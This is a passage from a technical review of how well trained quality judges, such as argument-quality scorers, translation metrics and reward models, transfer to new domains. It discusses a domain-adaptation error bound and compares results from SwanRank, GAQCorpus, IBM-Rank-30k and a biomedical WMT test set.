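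In-domain tests can't expose this problem, since a local cue works just as well on new texts from the same source. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise it for judges of translation quality in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*. Developers build these judges by adding new parameters to an existing language model and training the whole model on human ratings. The ratings come mainly from WMT, an annual series of translation competitions that tend to use the same kinds of text each year, such as news. The WMT organisers had described the fine-tuned judges as robust to different domains. Zouhar and colleagues ask how much of this apparent robustness came from testing the judges on text that resembled their training data.

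Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, go further and argue that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a "task-specific classifier" overfitted to its data. Developers deliberately vary the tasks when they train language models to follow instructions, but judge training typically uses one task and one fixed prompt. Judge training may therefore destroy abilities the original model had, such as rating only the factual accuracy of an answer when told to. Part of their evidence is that three differently built judges, trained on the same data, agreed with one another far more than with GPT-4 (see "Reward models and language-model judges across genres of writing"). Three of the four published judges they examined were trained on verdicts from GPT models rather than people, so those three fall outside the strict definition of a learned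 judge. However, the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on who supplied the labels.

People who hold this view can accept that a shared trait exists, and only doubt that the usual training finds it. Both camps expect a judge trained on one genre to do badly on another, but they disagree about a judge trained on five genres and tested on a sixth. Training on several genres might force the judge towards a general rule, or it might just teach it five sets of genre-specific cues.

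*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) reports similar shortcut learning in a related task, deciding whether a sentence is an argument. It also attributes the poor transfer partly to the collections, which define "argument" differently and label it inconsistently, a problem that better training on one collection would not fix.

### The perspectivist view

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an argument can have several valid assessments and "no unequivocal ground truth". Whether an argument persuades depends on its intended audience, and readers differ in their values, experience and personality, so an average of their ratings may not reflect any one reader's judgment. A judge trained on such averages therefore models the panel that supplied the ratings, and using it in a new domain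 with different readers means applying that panel's taste to text meant for them.

Developers can rarely check how far two panels differ. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of argument-quality ratings and found individual ratings for only 24 of them. For 45, they found no information about the annotators' backgrounds. In three cases, the collectors had excluded annotators for disagreeing with the others, which treats a different perspective as an error. Romberg and colleagues want future collections to keep every rating and to sample annotators from a defined population. A judge could then predict how ratings are distributed, or how a particular kind of reader would rate a text.

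The question annotators are asked matters in the same way. Ng and colleagues wrote separate definitions for reviews and forum answers, so even if the same readers applied both faithfully, a judge trained on their ratings could still have two different targets to learn.

Romberg and colleagues concede that some disagreement comes from mistakes or ambiguous texts, but they take the low to moderate agreement among the experts who developed the quality scheme as a clear sign of subjectivity. The low agreement does suggest subjectivity, but vague categories could also have caused it. A reader who repeatedly differed from the others in the same direction would be better evidence. Averaging ratings hides such readers, and they are also hard to model. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) find that models of individual annotators do better on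 people who tend to agree with others than on those who don't (see "Annotators who disagree about quality").

### A bound on the error after transfer

A theorem from machine learning helps to locate the disagreement. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, learns from a source domain $S$ and then works in a target domain $T$. A pairwise judge fits this description, since it decides whether the first of two texts is the better one. For any judge $h$ from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of judges that the training method could produce,

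$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the *target error*, the share of pairs in the new domain on which the judge disagrees with people. The *source error* $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same share in the old domain, which equals one minus the in-domain pairwise accuracy.

The middle term measures the *divergence* between the domains. Half the divergence is the largest difference, for any two judges in $\mathcal{H}$, between how often they disagree with each other on source pairs and how often they do so on target pairs. For example, if a judge that relies on length and one that relies on relevance pick the same winner in all debate pairs but different winners in 40% of review pairs, half the divergence is at least 0.4. The debate ratings then can't be used to tell which of the two judges is more accurate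 on reviews. Estimating the divergence requires texts from both domains but no ratings. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell the domains apart, and the more easily it succeeds, the larger the estimate.

The last term is the combined error of the best single judge for both domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no judge in the set can satisfy both groups of annotators, however it was trained.

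The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the best joint judge, and write $\varepsilon(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target pair, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

The rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence, by the definition of divergence. They can disagree on a source pair only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms and combining the source and target errors of $h^*$ into $\lambda$ gives the bound. With a source error of 0.20, half a divergence of 0.05 and a $\lambda$ of 0.10, the judge gets at most 35% of target pairs wrong.

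The divergence is central to the local-cue view. Ben-David and colleagues use Amazon reviews as an example. Reviewers describe books and kitchenware in different words ("heart-wrenching" is used of novels but rarely of deep fryers), so a classifier trained on book reviews misses many of the words that matter for kitchenware. Yet a single classifier that included the positive and negative words for both would work on both, so $\lambda$ is small even though the divergence is large.

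Perspectivists stress $\lambda$, which can be large even when two panels rate exactly the same pairs of texts and the divergence is therefore zero. If the panels prefer opposite texts in 30% of pairs, any judge must contradict one panel on each of those pairs, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.30.

On the shared-trait view, both terms should be small once training is varied. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a bound for several sources, in which the divergence is between the target and a weighted mixture of the sources. A mixture can be closer to the target than any single source is. For example, a forum where half the posts resemble debates and half resemble reviews is far from either genre but close to an equal mixture of the two. The theorem still requires a single judge that does well on both the mixture and the target. Wu and Choudhury's bound for DIAL contains only the source error and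 a term for the distance between domains. It has no counterpart to $\lambda$ because they assume one true reward function for both domains, an assumption perspectivists reject.

### Why the bound cannot decide between the views

Because this is only an upper bound on a judge's error, a judge may transfer well even when both extra terms are large. The bound is especially uninformative for modern language models, which can easily recognise a restaurant review. A flexible enough set $\mathcal{H}$ therefore contains two judges that agree on every debate pair and disagree on every pair of reviews. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound does not rule out total failure. Even with simple linear classifiers, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above one half, and Ben-David and colleagues warned against reading their curves as estimates of the true error.

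Noise also inflates $\lambda$. Even the perfect judge in the example with ten raters gets 18% of random pairs wrong, so for two such domains $\lambda$ is at least 0.36, even if all annotators share one standard. Only the excess over 0.36 can count as evidence of conflicting standards.

If the error rises by 0.20 after transfer, the bound implies that half the divergence and $\lambda$ add up to at least 0.20. It doesn't show which of the two is responsible, and $\lambda$ can't be measured without ratings from the target. The split between them also depends on the judge. A flexible judge can learn one standard for debates and another for reviews, which keeps $\lambda$ low even if the two panels meant different things by quality.

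Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no method can use rated source texts and unrated target texts alone to guarantee success on the target texts, unless the two sets are similar and some single model does well on both. Assuming that identical texts would get identical ratings in the two domains isn't enough.

Making the domains look alike, as DIAL does, can make transfer worse. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with numbers on a line, which can be read as text lengths. Suppose notes run from 0 to 100 words and are good above 50, while essays run from 200 to 300 words and are good below 250. The rule "good between 50 and 250 words" is perfect for both. If we describe each text only by its position within its own genre's range, notes and essays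 become indistinguishable, but the upper half is good among notes and bad among essays. A judge that is right about every note is then wrong about every essay. The alignment has removed the divergence but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

### What each view predicts

If quality is largely one trait, a judge trained on several domains should do about as well on each as a judge trained on that domain alone. This is a lenient test, because a flexible judge could pass it by learning a separate rule for each domain. A stricter test is to leave one domain out of training and check whether the judge's performance on it approaches in-domain performance as the number of training domains grows.

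If judges learn local cues, their zero-shot performance on a new genre should fall towards that of surface baselines, such as length for arguments or word overlap with a reference for translations, because most of what they learned beyond those cues would not transfer. Training on a few ratings from the new genre should then recover much of the loss, since the underlying language model already represents the content and training only has to change which features affect the score. About a thousand biomedical ratings had roughly this effect on one translation judge (see "Translation metrics and essay scorers on unfamiliar material").

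If ratings depend on who the readers are and what they are asked, a judge's remaining error should depend on the annotators and the question, not the genre. The judge should still agree with the original panel on new genres if the instructions stay the same, but agree less with a different panel, even on familiar texts. Training on more texts rated by the original panel would not improve agreement with the new one.

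A successful repair with target ratings is weaker evidence for local cues than it looks. New ratings bring in new texts and a new panel's standards at the same time. In the bound that Ben-David and colleagues derived for mixed training, more weight on the target ratings shrinks the penalties for divergence and for $\lambda$ together. (With enough target ratings the source ratings become a burden. In an illustration based roughly on their review data, that point came at about 3,130 target examples.) Separating the explanations requires changing one thing at a time:

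| What changes after training | Shared trait, varied training | Local cues | Perspectivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of text | Little loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Only the raters or the question | Little loss | Little loss | Large loss |

Losses here are measured relative to each domain's noise ceiling. Few experiments are this clean, and some favour one answer by design. For instance, Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL by machine-translating rated English posts into Korean, Thai and Chinese while keeping the preferences from the original posts (see "Training a judge where people can rate and using it where they cannot"). Such a test can show whether a judge handles unfamiliar wording, but not whether Korean readers would have preferred the same answers.

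## Argument scorers moved between Q&A posts, debates and reviews

The mildest test of transfer changes only the topic. For example, a judge learns from sentences about gun control, then scores sentences about gay marriage from the same kind of website on the same scale. Researchers have run this test on arguments and have also tried larger changes, such as moving from short debating points to restaurant reviews. Most of these experiments used BERT or simpler models, so the scores are out of date. The drop in score with each change is more informative, though it may be smaller for newer language models.

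### From one debate topic to another

Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015), in *Argument Mining*, wanted to find sentences in online debates that make a clear point on their own, to use in automatic summaries. They sampled 5,374 sentences from forum posts on gun control, gay marriage, the death penalty and evolution. Seven crowd workers rated each sentence on a slider from hard to easy to interpret. "But guns were made specifically to kill people" scored 0.94, and "Sorry but you fail again" scored 0. Later researchers call this collection SwanRank.

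The judges were regression models that used features a program can count, such as words, sentence length and sequences of parts of speech. The team compared each judge's error with that of a model that always guesses the average human score of the test sentences:

$$\text{RRSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (j_i-h_i)^2}{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

This is the root relative squared error, which is 0 for a perfect judge and 1 for a judge no better than guessing the average. The columns below are the topics the team tested each judge on.

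| Trained on | Gun control | Gay marriage | Death penalty | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Gay marriage | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Death penalty | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Evolution | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.94 |

Transfer between gun control and gay marriage worked fairly well. The judge trained on gay marriage explained about 33% of the variance in the gun-control scores, compared with 47% for the judge trained on gun control itself. Most of the other transfers did about as well as guessing the average score, or worse.

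The values above 1 overstate the failure because this measure, like QWK, penalises a constant offset. People rated the death-penalty sentences 0.62 on average, against 0.48 for gun control. Predicting 0.48 for every death-penalty sentence would give a value of about 1.18. The transferred judge's value was 1.13, so it may have ranked the sentences slightly better than chance while scoring nearly all of them too low.

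The averages differed partly because the team changed its sampling. After collecting ratings for gun control and gay marriage, it added a filter that dropped sentences without topic-specific vocabulary, which removed 39% of the death-penalty sentences and 85% of those on evolution. The filter probably also removed an easy cue, sentence length. Length was the feature most correlated with the ratings for gun control and gay marriage, and length alone reduced the error to 0.87 and 0.89. On the two filtered topics, the error using length alone was 1.01 and 0.99. Even judges trained on the filtered topics barely beat the average there, so they had learned little that could transfer to another topic.

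The choice of features strongly affected transfer between gun control and gay marriage. Judges that used only words and word pairs had an error of 0.79 on their own topic, but 0.96 and 1.00 on the other. Judges that used only parts of speech had errors of 0.80 and 0.83 on their own topic, and only slightly higher errors of 0.81 and 0.85 on the other. This fits the local-cue view, because vocabulary that helped within a topic was nearly useless outside it, while grammatical patterns carried over.

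Swanson and colleagues also trained judges on ratings from two topics at once, giving each feature a general weight and a separate weight for each topic. Judges trained on gun control and any one other topic had an error of 0.74 or 0.75 on gun control, compared with 0.73 for training on gun control alone, so adding a second topic brought no measurable improvement. Training on all four topics gave similar errors (0.74 for gun control and 0.72 for gay marriage).

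Gretz and colleagues later used BERT to repeat the most successful transfer to each topic, with their own random splits of the data. When BERT read only the sentence, its errors on the two easier topics, gay marriage and gun control, were 0.80 and 0.82, about the same as the best older results. When it also read the name of the topic, they fell to 0.65 and 0.71, lower than the older judges' errors even when those judges were trained and tested on the same topic. Much of the loss between topics therefore came from the features used in 2015. It also makes sense that the topic name helped, since a judge can't tell whether a sentence is relevant without knowing the topic. On the death penalty and evolution, BERT's errors were still high, at 0.96 and 1.01.

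### Three genres with shared dimensions

Lauscher and colleagues varied the domain as well as the topic in GAQCorpus, a collection of 5,285 texts. It has 2,085 answers from Yahoo Answers, 2,100 posts from debate forums and 1,100 restaurant reviews from Yelp. Users had marked the Yahoo answers as best, and most of ten raters considered them argumentative. The debate posts are mainly opening posts from Change My View, a forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The team treated a review as an argument because its text supports a claim, the star rating.

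The team trained three kinds of BERT judge. The first predicts a single score, so overall quality, cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness each require a separate judge. The second predicts all four scores from one shared representation of the text and is trained to minimise the sum of the four errors. The third predicts cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness first, then uses those predictions as extra inputs for overall quality. The second kind gave the best in-domain result in 7 of 12 cases (four scores in three domains).

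The table shows correlations with human ratings of overall quality. The in-domain row gives the best of the three designs for each domain, and the two rows below it use the design with four side-by-side scores.

| | Q&A posts | Debates | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length baseline | 0.406 | 0.420 | 0.365 |
| Trained on the same domain | 0.667 | 0.537 | 0.605 |
| Trained on all three domains | 0.681 | 0.562 | 0.633 |
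| Trained on IBM arguments, then on all three domains | 0.666 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Trained on IBM arguments only | 0.392 | 0.317 | 0.154 |
| Number of test texts | 500 | 538 | 100 |

If the correlations are converted to pairwise accuracy, the in-domain judge for Q&A posts would rank about 73% of random pairs correctly, and a character count would rank 63% correctly. The figures are 71% and 62% for reviews. For debates they are 68% and 64%, so the trained judge improves on the character count by only about four points. Lauscher and colleagues write that the single-score BERT judges beat length by a large margin in all cases. That overstates the result for the reasonableness of debate posts, where the correlation was 0.418 for the judge and 0.377 for length. Experts and crowd workers also agreed least on debates (see "Annotators who disagree about quality"), so noisy ratings may explain part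 of the weak result.

Joint training beat the best in-domain judge in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the reasonableness of Q&A posts, where the correlation fell from 0.665 to 0.657. The gains were mostly small. The average change was about +0.01 for Q&A posts, +0.02 for debates and +0.04 for reviews. Reviews had the most to gain from extra data because they had only 700 training texts, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other domains.

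Each side of these comparisons uses the best of three designs, chosen on the test set, which can make either side look better than it is. The choice of design doesn't explain the result, though, because joint training still does better in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.02, with the side-by-side design alone.

The 11 wins out of 12 are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would provide. The four scores in each domain are for the same texts, and people's ratings on the four are highly correlated, so the 12 cases are closer to three independent tests. The samples are also small. The in-domain correlation is 0.605 on 100 reviews (95% interval 0.46 to 0.72) and 0.537 on debates (0.47 to 0.59), and the jointly trained results fall well within both intervals. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't report one. It is safer to conclude that one judge could score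 all three domains about as well as three specialised judges.

The shared-trait view predicts this result, but the test is lenient, because a judge could pass it with a separate rule for each genre. The joint judge also trained on 2,902 texts instead of 700 to 1,109, and the extra texts may only have helped it represent English prose slightly better. The paper's main experiments never leave one of the three domains out of training. GAQCorpus would have suited that stricter test well, because its rating scheme and limits on text length stay the same across genres.

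### Between GAQCorpus and IBM's short arguments

Lauscher and colleagues tested transfer between GAQCorpus and IBM-Rank-30k, a collection of 30,497 short arguments built by Gretz and colleagues. The texts have little in common. One top-rated argument in the IBM collection reads "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor". In a GAQCorpus review, a customer praises several dishes at a Chinese restaurant in Pittsburgh but is disappointed by the tea.

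Within the IBM collection, Gretz and colleagues reached r = 0.52 with BERT on topics it had not seen in training, while length alone reached only 0.21. Noisy ratings partly explain why the correlation was not higher. The team split the ten votes on each argument into two sets of five, and the scores from the two sets correlated at 0.42. By the Spearman-Brown formula, all ten votes together have a reliability of about 0.59, which limits the correlation a scorer could be expected to reach to about 0.77. A correlation of 0.52 is respectable for a method trained only on short texts and yes/no votes.

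The BERT judge that Lauscher and colleagues trained on the IBM ratings reached a correlation of 0.492 on IBM's test set. When they applied it to GAQCorpus without further training, it did worse than a character count in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the effectiveness of Q&A posts, where the judge reached 0.426 and the character count 0.390. On reviews, the judge's correlation with overall quality was 0.154, which corresponds to ranking 55% of random pairs correctly.

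Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The interval around 0.154 for 100 reviews runs from −0.04 to 0.34, and the judge and the length baseline are nearly equal on the overall quality of Q&A posts. But on the cogency of debate posts, the judge reached 0.274 and the length baseline 0.437, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. The judge's scores might still contain useful information that length doesn't capture. A partial correlation would show whether they do, but the paper doesn't report one.

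Transfer in the other direction went somewhat better. On IBM's test set, the judge trained on debate posts reached r = 0.336 for overall quality, the one trained on Q&A posts 0.258 and the one trained on reviews 0.150. Only the review judge fell below the length baseline of 0.21. Training on all three domains gave 0.313, slightly less than training on debates alone. The two extra genres added about 1,800 training texts but didn't help, although on the shared-trait view more varied training should have helped with an unfamiliar domain.

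These transfers change the genre, the raters, the question and the length of the texts all at once. IBM's arguments have 35 to 210 characters, or at most about 40 words, whereas GAQCorpus texts have 70 to 200 words. Falk and Lapesa (2023), in *Bridging Argument Quality and Deliberative Quality Annotations with Adapters*, give averages of 18 and 109 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The two length ranges don't overlap, so a judge has to extrapolate any relation between length and quality that it learned in one collection to the other.

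All three domains have the same length limits, so length cannot explain why reviews did so much worse than the other two. Dividing the IBM judge's correlation by the in-domain one gives a rough comparison between domains of different difficulty. The IBM judge reached 59% of the in-domain correlation on both Q&A posts (0.392 of 0.667) and debates, but only 25% on reviews. Reaching 59% on reviews would have meant a correlation of about 0.36, just outside the interval. Reviews were also the worst source for transfer to IBM's arguments, and chance is an unlikely explanation there because that test set contains thousands of arguments.

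Something specific to reviews must therefore be involved, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the genre from that of the special instructions annotators received for it. The genre is a plausible cause. When experts examined IBM's arguments, relevance to the issue was among the dimensions that best separated good arguments from bad ones. A judge that relies on relevance to a public controversy has little basis for scoring descriptions of food.

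The experiments also give some evidence about what IBM's raters meant by quality. Gretz and colleagues suspected that effectiveness played a large part, and the IBM judge did correlate better with effectiveness than with any other score in all three GAQCorpus domains, by 0.03 to 0.06. Lauscher and colleagues also cite the reverse test, in which the effectiveness scores of their own judges usually matched IBM's ratings best. But the differences there are tiny, with the four scores of the judge trained on debates correlating with IBM's ratings at 0.331 to 0.336. For the judge trained on Q&A posts, cogency correlated best.

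Finally, the team took the judge trained on IBM's arguments and continued training it on all three GAQCorpus domains. Its correlation with overall quality rose to 0.666, 0.543 and 0.568, an almost complete recovery. However, the joint judge that had never seen IBM's arguments did better in all but 2 of the 12 cases, the effectiveness of Q&A posts and of debates, and by 0.02 on average across all 12. The recovery thus came from the GAQCorpus ratings. Plain BERT learned at least as much from them, so training first on the much larger IBM collection added nothing on average. This weakens the result's apparent support for the local-cue prediction that some ratings from the new domain can repair a judge.

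### Four collections of short arguments

Fromm and colleagues tested more combinations by training the same BERT-based judge on each of four collections and testing it on all four, always on topics absent from training. SwanRank and UKPConvArg come from debate portals. UKPConvArg has 1,052 arguments, scored from comparisons in which people chose the more convincing of two arguments. IBM-ArgQ, the collection by Toledo and colleagues, and IBM-Rank-30k both contain arguments that people wrote on request and use the question about a friend's speech.

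The table gives Pearson correlations, which are the same in the preprint and the 2023 published version. The bottom row shows judges trained on the three collections other than the one in the column.

| Trained on | Number of arguments | UKPConvArg | SwanRank | IBM-ArgQ | IBM-Rank-30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 1,052 | 0.190 | 0.425 | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| SwanRank | 5,375 | 0.189 | 0.475 | 0.171 | 0.080 |
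| IBM-ArgQ | 5,300 | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.342 | 0.389 |
| IBM-Rank-30k | 30,497 | 0.262 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.481 |
| The three others | | 0.233 | 0.491 | 0.384 | 0.465 |

Judges transfer well between the two IBM collections. On IBM-ArgQ, the judge trained on the larger IBM-Rank-30k even beats the one trained on IBM-ArgQ. Judges trained on the debate portals almost completely fail on IBM-Rank-30k, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.08. Training set size can't explain this, at least for SwanRank, which is about as large as IBM-ArgQ. The judge trained on IBM-ArgQ reached 0.389 on IBM-Rank-30k.

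Fromm and colleagues conclude that changing the domain harms a judge's performance much more than changing the notion of quality. Their evidence on quality notions is that a judge trained to predict convincingness on UKPConvArg reached 0.425 on SwanRank, where people had rated ease of interpretation, compared with 0.475 for a judge trained on SwanRank itself. In the other direction, a SwanRank judge did as well on UKPConvArg as that collection's own judge, but both reached only 0.19, which left little room for a drop.

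This conclusion goes further than the design allows. No two collections share a question but differ in domain, so every move between a debate portal and an IBM collection changes both. The failure at 0.03 and 0.08 could come from the genre, the question, the raters or a combination. The experiment doesn't rule out the perspectivist view, though on that view the loss between the two debate-portal collections should have been larger than Fromm and colleagues found.

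Length may also help explain the good transfer from UKPConvArg to SwanRank, but the transfer table has no length baseline. In the 2015 results on SwanRank, sentence length alone had an error of 0.87 on gun control and 0.89 on gay marriage, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.49 and 0.46. It was useless on the other two topics. Judges that gave higher scores to longer sentences could therefore agree with people on two of the four topics without capturing much about interpretability or convincingness.

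Comparing these results with those on GAQCorpus weakens the case that text length is the main obstacle to transfer. SwanRank sentences average 19 tokens, almost exactly the length of IBM's arguments, yet a judge trained on them reached only 0.08 on IBM-Rank-30k. A judge trained on just 1,093 GAQCorpus debate posts, which are several times longer, reached 0.336. The two papers used different splits and training procedures, so the exact difference means little, but those details are unlikely to explain all of it. GAQCorpus raters judged the quality of whole arguments, while SwanRank raters judged how easy it was to interpret single sentences cut from longer exchanges. A clear sentence such as "We didn't evolve from apes" scored 0.97 on SwanRank, although few people would recommend using it as is in a speech.

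The advice to train on everything available is based on the bottom row of the table. When Fromm and colleagues trained a judge on every collection except IBM-Rank-30k, it reached 0.465 on IBM-Rank-30k, close to the 0.481 of a judge trained on that collection. For each of the other three collections, a judge trained on all the others did better than one trained on the collection itself.

But whichever collection was left out, the training data still included a similar one. The judge trained without IBM-Rank-30k had trained on IBM-ArgQ, which has the same kind of text and the same question. The judge trained without SwanRank had trained on UKPConvArg, which comes from another debate portal. This tests transfer to a new collection from a familiar domain, not to a new domain. Testing a new domain would have required leaving out both IBM collections or both debate-portal collections. The closest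 results in the table are 0.03 and 0.08, from judges that each trained on a single debate-portal collection.

One comparison in the table does favour varied training. Training on IBM-ArgQ alone gave 0.389 on IBM-Rank-30k, and adding the two debate-portal collections raised this to 0.465, although each of them was nearly useless by itself. Ratings from other domains may help once a judge has some from the right one, which would match the joint training results on GAQCorpus, where reviews gained the most. But the amount of training data also more than doubled, which could explain the gain. Oddly, the judge trained without SwanRank scored 0.491 on it, while judges trained on SwanRank and two other collections scored only 0.420 to 0.458. If adding the right training data can appear to lower scores by several points, differences of that size elsewhere in the table aren't reliable either.

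Testing a model on the same named quality dimension it was trained on does not seem to help much either. *The generalizability of argument quality dimensions in NLP models*, a master's thesis by Nguyen (2023), compared models on datasets for dimensions such as sufficiency, effectiveness and convincingness. The models were not much more accurate on the dimension they had learned than on others. This could mean that the dimensions share a common core, or that the datasets differ so much in other ways that a shared label makes no difference.

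### Predicting when a moderator steps in

A judge's scores can also be useful for decisions that aren't framed as ratings. Falk and Lapesa tested this with moderation on an online public consultation platform. Of the 1,098 comments they used, 222 had led a moderator to intervene, often because of the comment's quality.

They first trained 20 adapters, one for each quality dimension. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters inside a language model, here RoBERTa, whose own parameters stay fixed. The dimensions came from six collections, including GAQCorpus, IBM-Rank-30k, SwanRank and two from political science that covered traits such as respect, empathy and storytelling. A further training step then combined several adapters. With about 1,000 rated texts per collection, this significantly improved predictions for 8 of the 20 dimensions. For the effectiveness of GAQCorpus texts, the correlation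 rose from 0.49 to between 0.57 and 0.59, even in some combinations without the effectiveness adapter. This suggests that quality notions overlap, but it isn't zero-shot transfer, because the team used target ratings to learn how to combine the adapters.

For moderation, Falk and Lapesa trained a simple classifier on past interventions, using the 20 quality scores as input. They measured its performance with F1, which balances the share of flagged comments that had led to an intervention against the share of interventions that the classifier found.

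| Method | F1 for interventions | Average F1 over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Training all of RoBERTa on interventions | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Quality scores from separate adapters | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Quality scores from combined adapters | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Combined quality adapters plus one trained on interventions | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The quality scores were slightly better at finding comments that led to interventions than a language model trained directly on the task. But flagging every comment would give an F1 of 0.34 for interventions, because a fifth of the comments had led to one, and the best methods scored only 0.04 higher. The results also varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between the five test sets, about as much as the gap between methods. The average over both classes shows that the classifiers, unlike flagging everything, also recognised many harmless comments.

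In the best model, the adapter trained on user votes about the impact of arguments was the most active, followed by those for empathy and respect. The adapter trained on IBM's ratings also contributed, but moderators evidently respond to more than the strength of an argument. A platform that used only the IBM scorer to choose which comments moderators see would probably miss many rude ones.

### Rebuilding IBM's scorer

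Other researchers have long used IBM's scorer on texts from outside its training collection, for example to select arguments for summaries. IBM offered it through an online service until May 2024. After the service closed, Zelch, Hagen and colleagues rebuilt the scorer from the public ratings and the description by Gretz and colleagues, as reported in *Reproducing the Argument Quality Prediction of Project Debater* (2025). The original paper left out some details, including whether the final model was trained on the reliability-weighted means or on the MACE scores, which lie closer to 0 and 1, so Zelch and colleagues built both versions.

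Each version matched the published results on IBM's own test set, with correlations of about 0.53. Zelch and colleagues then compared them with the original on 1,133 sentences from args.me, a collection of texts from debate portals. They had saved the original's scores for these sentences before the service closed.

| Version trained on | r with people on IBM's test set | r with IBM's scorer on args.me | Typical difference from IBM's scorer on args.me |
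|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted means | 0.536 | 0.901 | 0.08 |
| MACE scores | 0.533 | 0.816 | 0.36 |

The typical difference here is the root mean squared difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team concluded that IBM had probably used the weighted means.

The correlation of 0.901 shows that Zelch and colleagues rebuilt the scorer successfully. It doesn't measure how accurate either scorer is on the args.me sentences, since nobody had rated them. The two scorers learned from the same ratings, so they probably share many of their mistakes. For example, Zelch and colleagues noticed that both had trouble recognising sentences that contained no argument, probably because the IBM collection has few of them.

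The closest available comparison with human ratings comes from Fromm and colleagues, who got a result of 0.370 with a judge trained on IBM-Rank-30k and tested on SwanRank. The SwanRank sentences also came from debate portals, but people had rated them for ease of interpretation, so the scorers may do better or worse at predicting which args.me sentences people would recommend.

Zelch and colleagues chose BERT so that others could run the scorer without a large language model. They cite Mirzakhmedova and colleagues (2024), who found that large language models agreed moderately with human annotators of argument quality. A large language model prompted to judge arguments doesn't depend on IBM's ratings, so it may not share their particular bias, but with only moderate agreement it could still have substantial biases of its own.

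The version trained on MACE scores also shows that in-domain results can be a poor guide to scores elsewhere. On IBM's test set, it correlated with human ratings practically as well as the other version did. On args.me, it scored 1,132 of the 1,133 sentences lower than IBM's scorer did, by 0.34 on average. A cut-off of 0.7 chosen for IBM's scorer would have rejected nearly every sentence if applied to this version's scores.

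## Translation metrics and essay scorers on unfamiliar material

When a judge agrees less with people on a new domain, its training may have been too narrow, or the domain may be harder for any judge. The experiments on arguments had little more than a character count to distinguish these explanations. Translation researchers, who call their judges metrics, can better distinguish them by running trained metrics on the same texts as several metrics that were never trained on human ratings.

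### A biomedical test set

The organisers of the 2022 WMT translation competition called metrics fine-tuned on human ratings "not only better, but also robust to different domains". They had tested the metrics on texts from news, e-commerce, social media and conversations. Zouhar and colleagues checked the claim on abstracts of biomedical papers, which share less vocabulary with those four domains than the four share with one another.

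The team took the output of 21 translation systems in 11 language pairs. It also commissioned new reference translations, the human versions that many metrics compare a system's output with, because non-native writers or even a machine might have produced the existing ones. Then 46 linguists with biomedical experience marked the errors in each segment (usually a sentence) and graded their severity, which gave about 25,000 scores.

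In the biomedical set, 72% of segments contained no error, compared with 45% in the WMT set. Because such differences affect correlations, Zouhar and colleagues measured each metric's lead over a baseline, the average of three metrics that only count surface matches with the reference. BLEU counts shared word sequences, chrF counts shared character sequences, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference. None of them has parameters tuned to a domain, so differences in their results between the two sets should mostly reflect the texts.

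The table averages the Kendall's τ with human scores that the paper gives for each metric.

| Type of metric | τ on WMT | τ on biomedical | Lead on WMT | Lead on biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface matches (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
| Pre-trained model, no ratings (BERTScore, two versions of PRISM) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings (five versions of COMET, UniTE, BLEURT) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |
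| Prompted language model (two versions of GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |

The fine-tuned metrics lost about two-thirds of their lead, but BERTScore and PRISM kept theirs. BERTScore compares words by the numbers a language model uses to represent them, and PRISM uses the probability that a paraphrasing or translation model assigns to the translation.

The surface metrics used as a baseline are less stable than the averages suggest. BLEU's τ rose from 0.134 to 0.213 on the biomedical texts, while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. The fine-tuned metrics' lead would have shrunk from 0.152 to 0.007 against BLEU alone, but only from 0.146 to 0.120 against TER alone. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on treating surface metrics as equally good in every domain.

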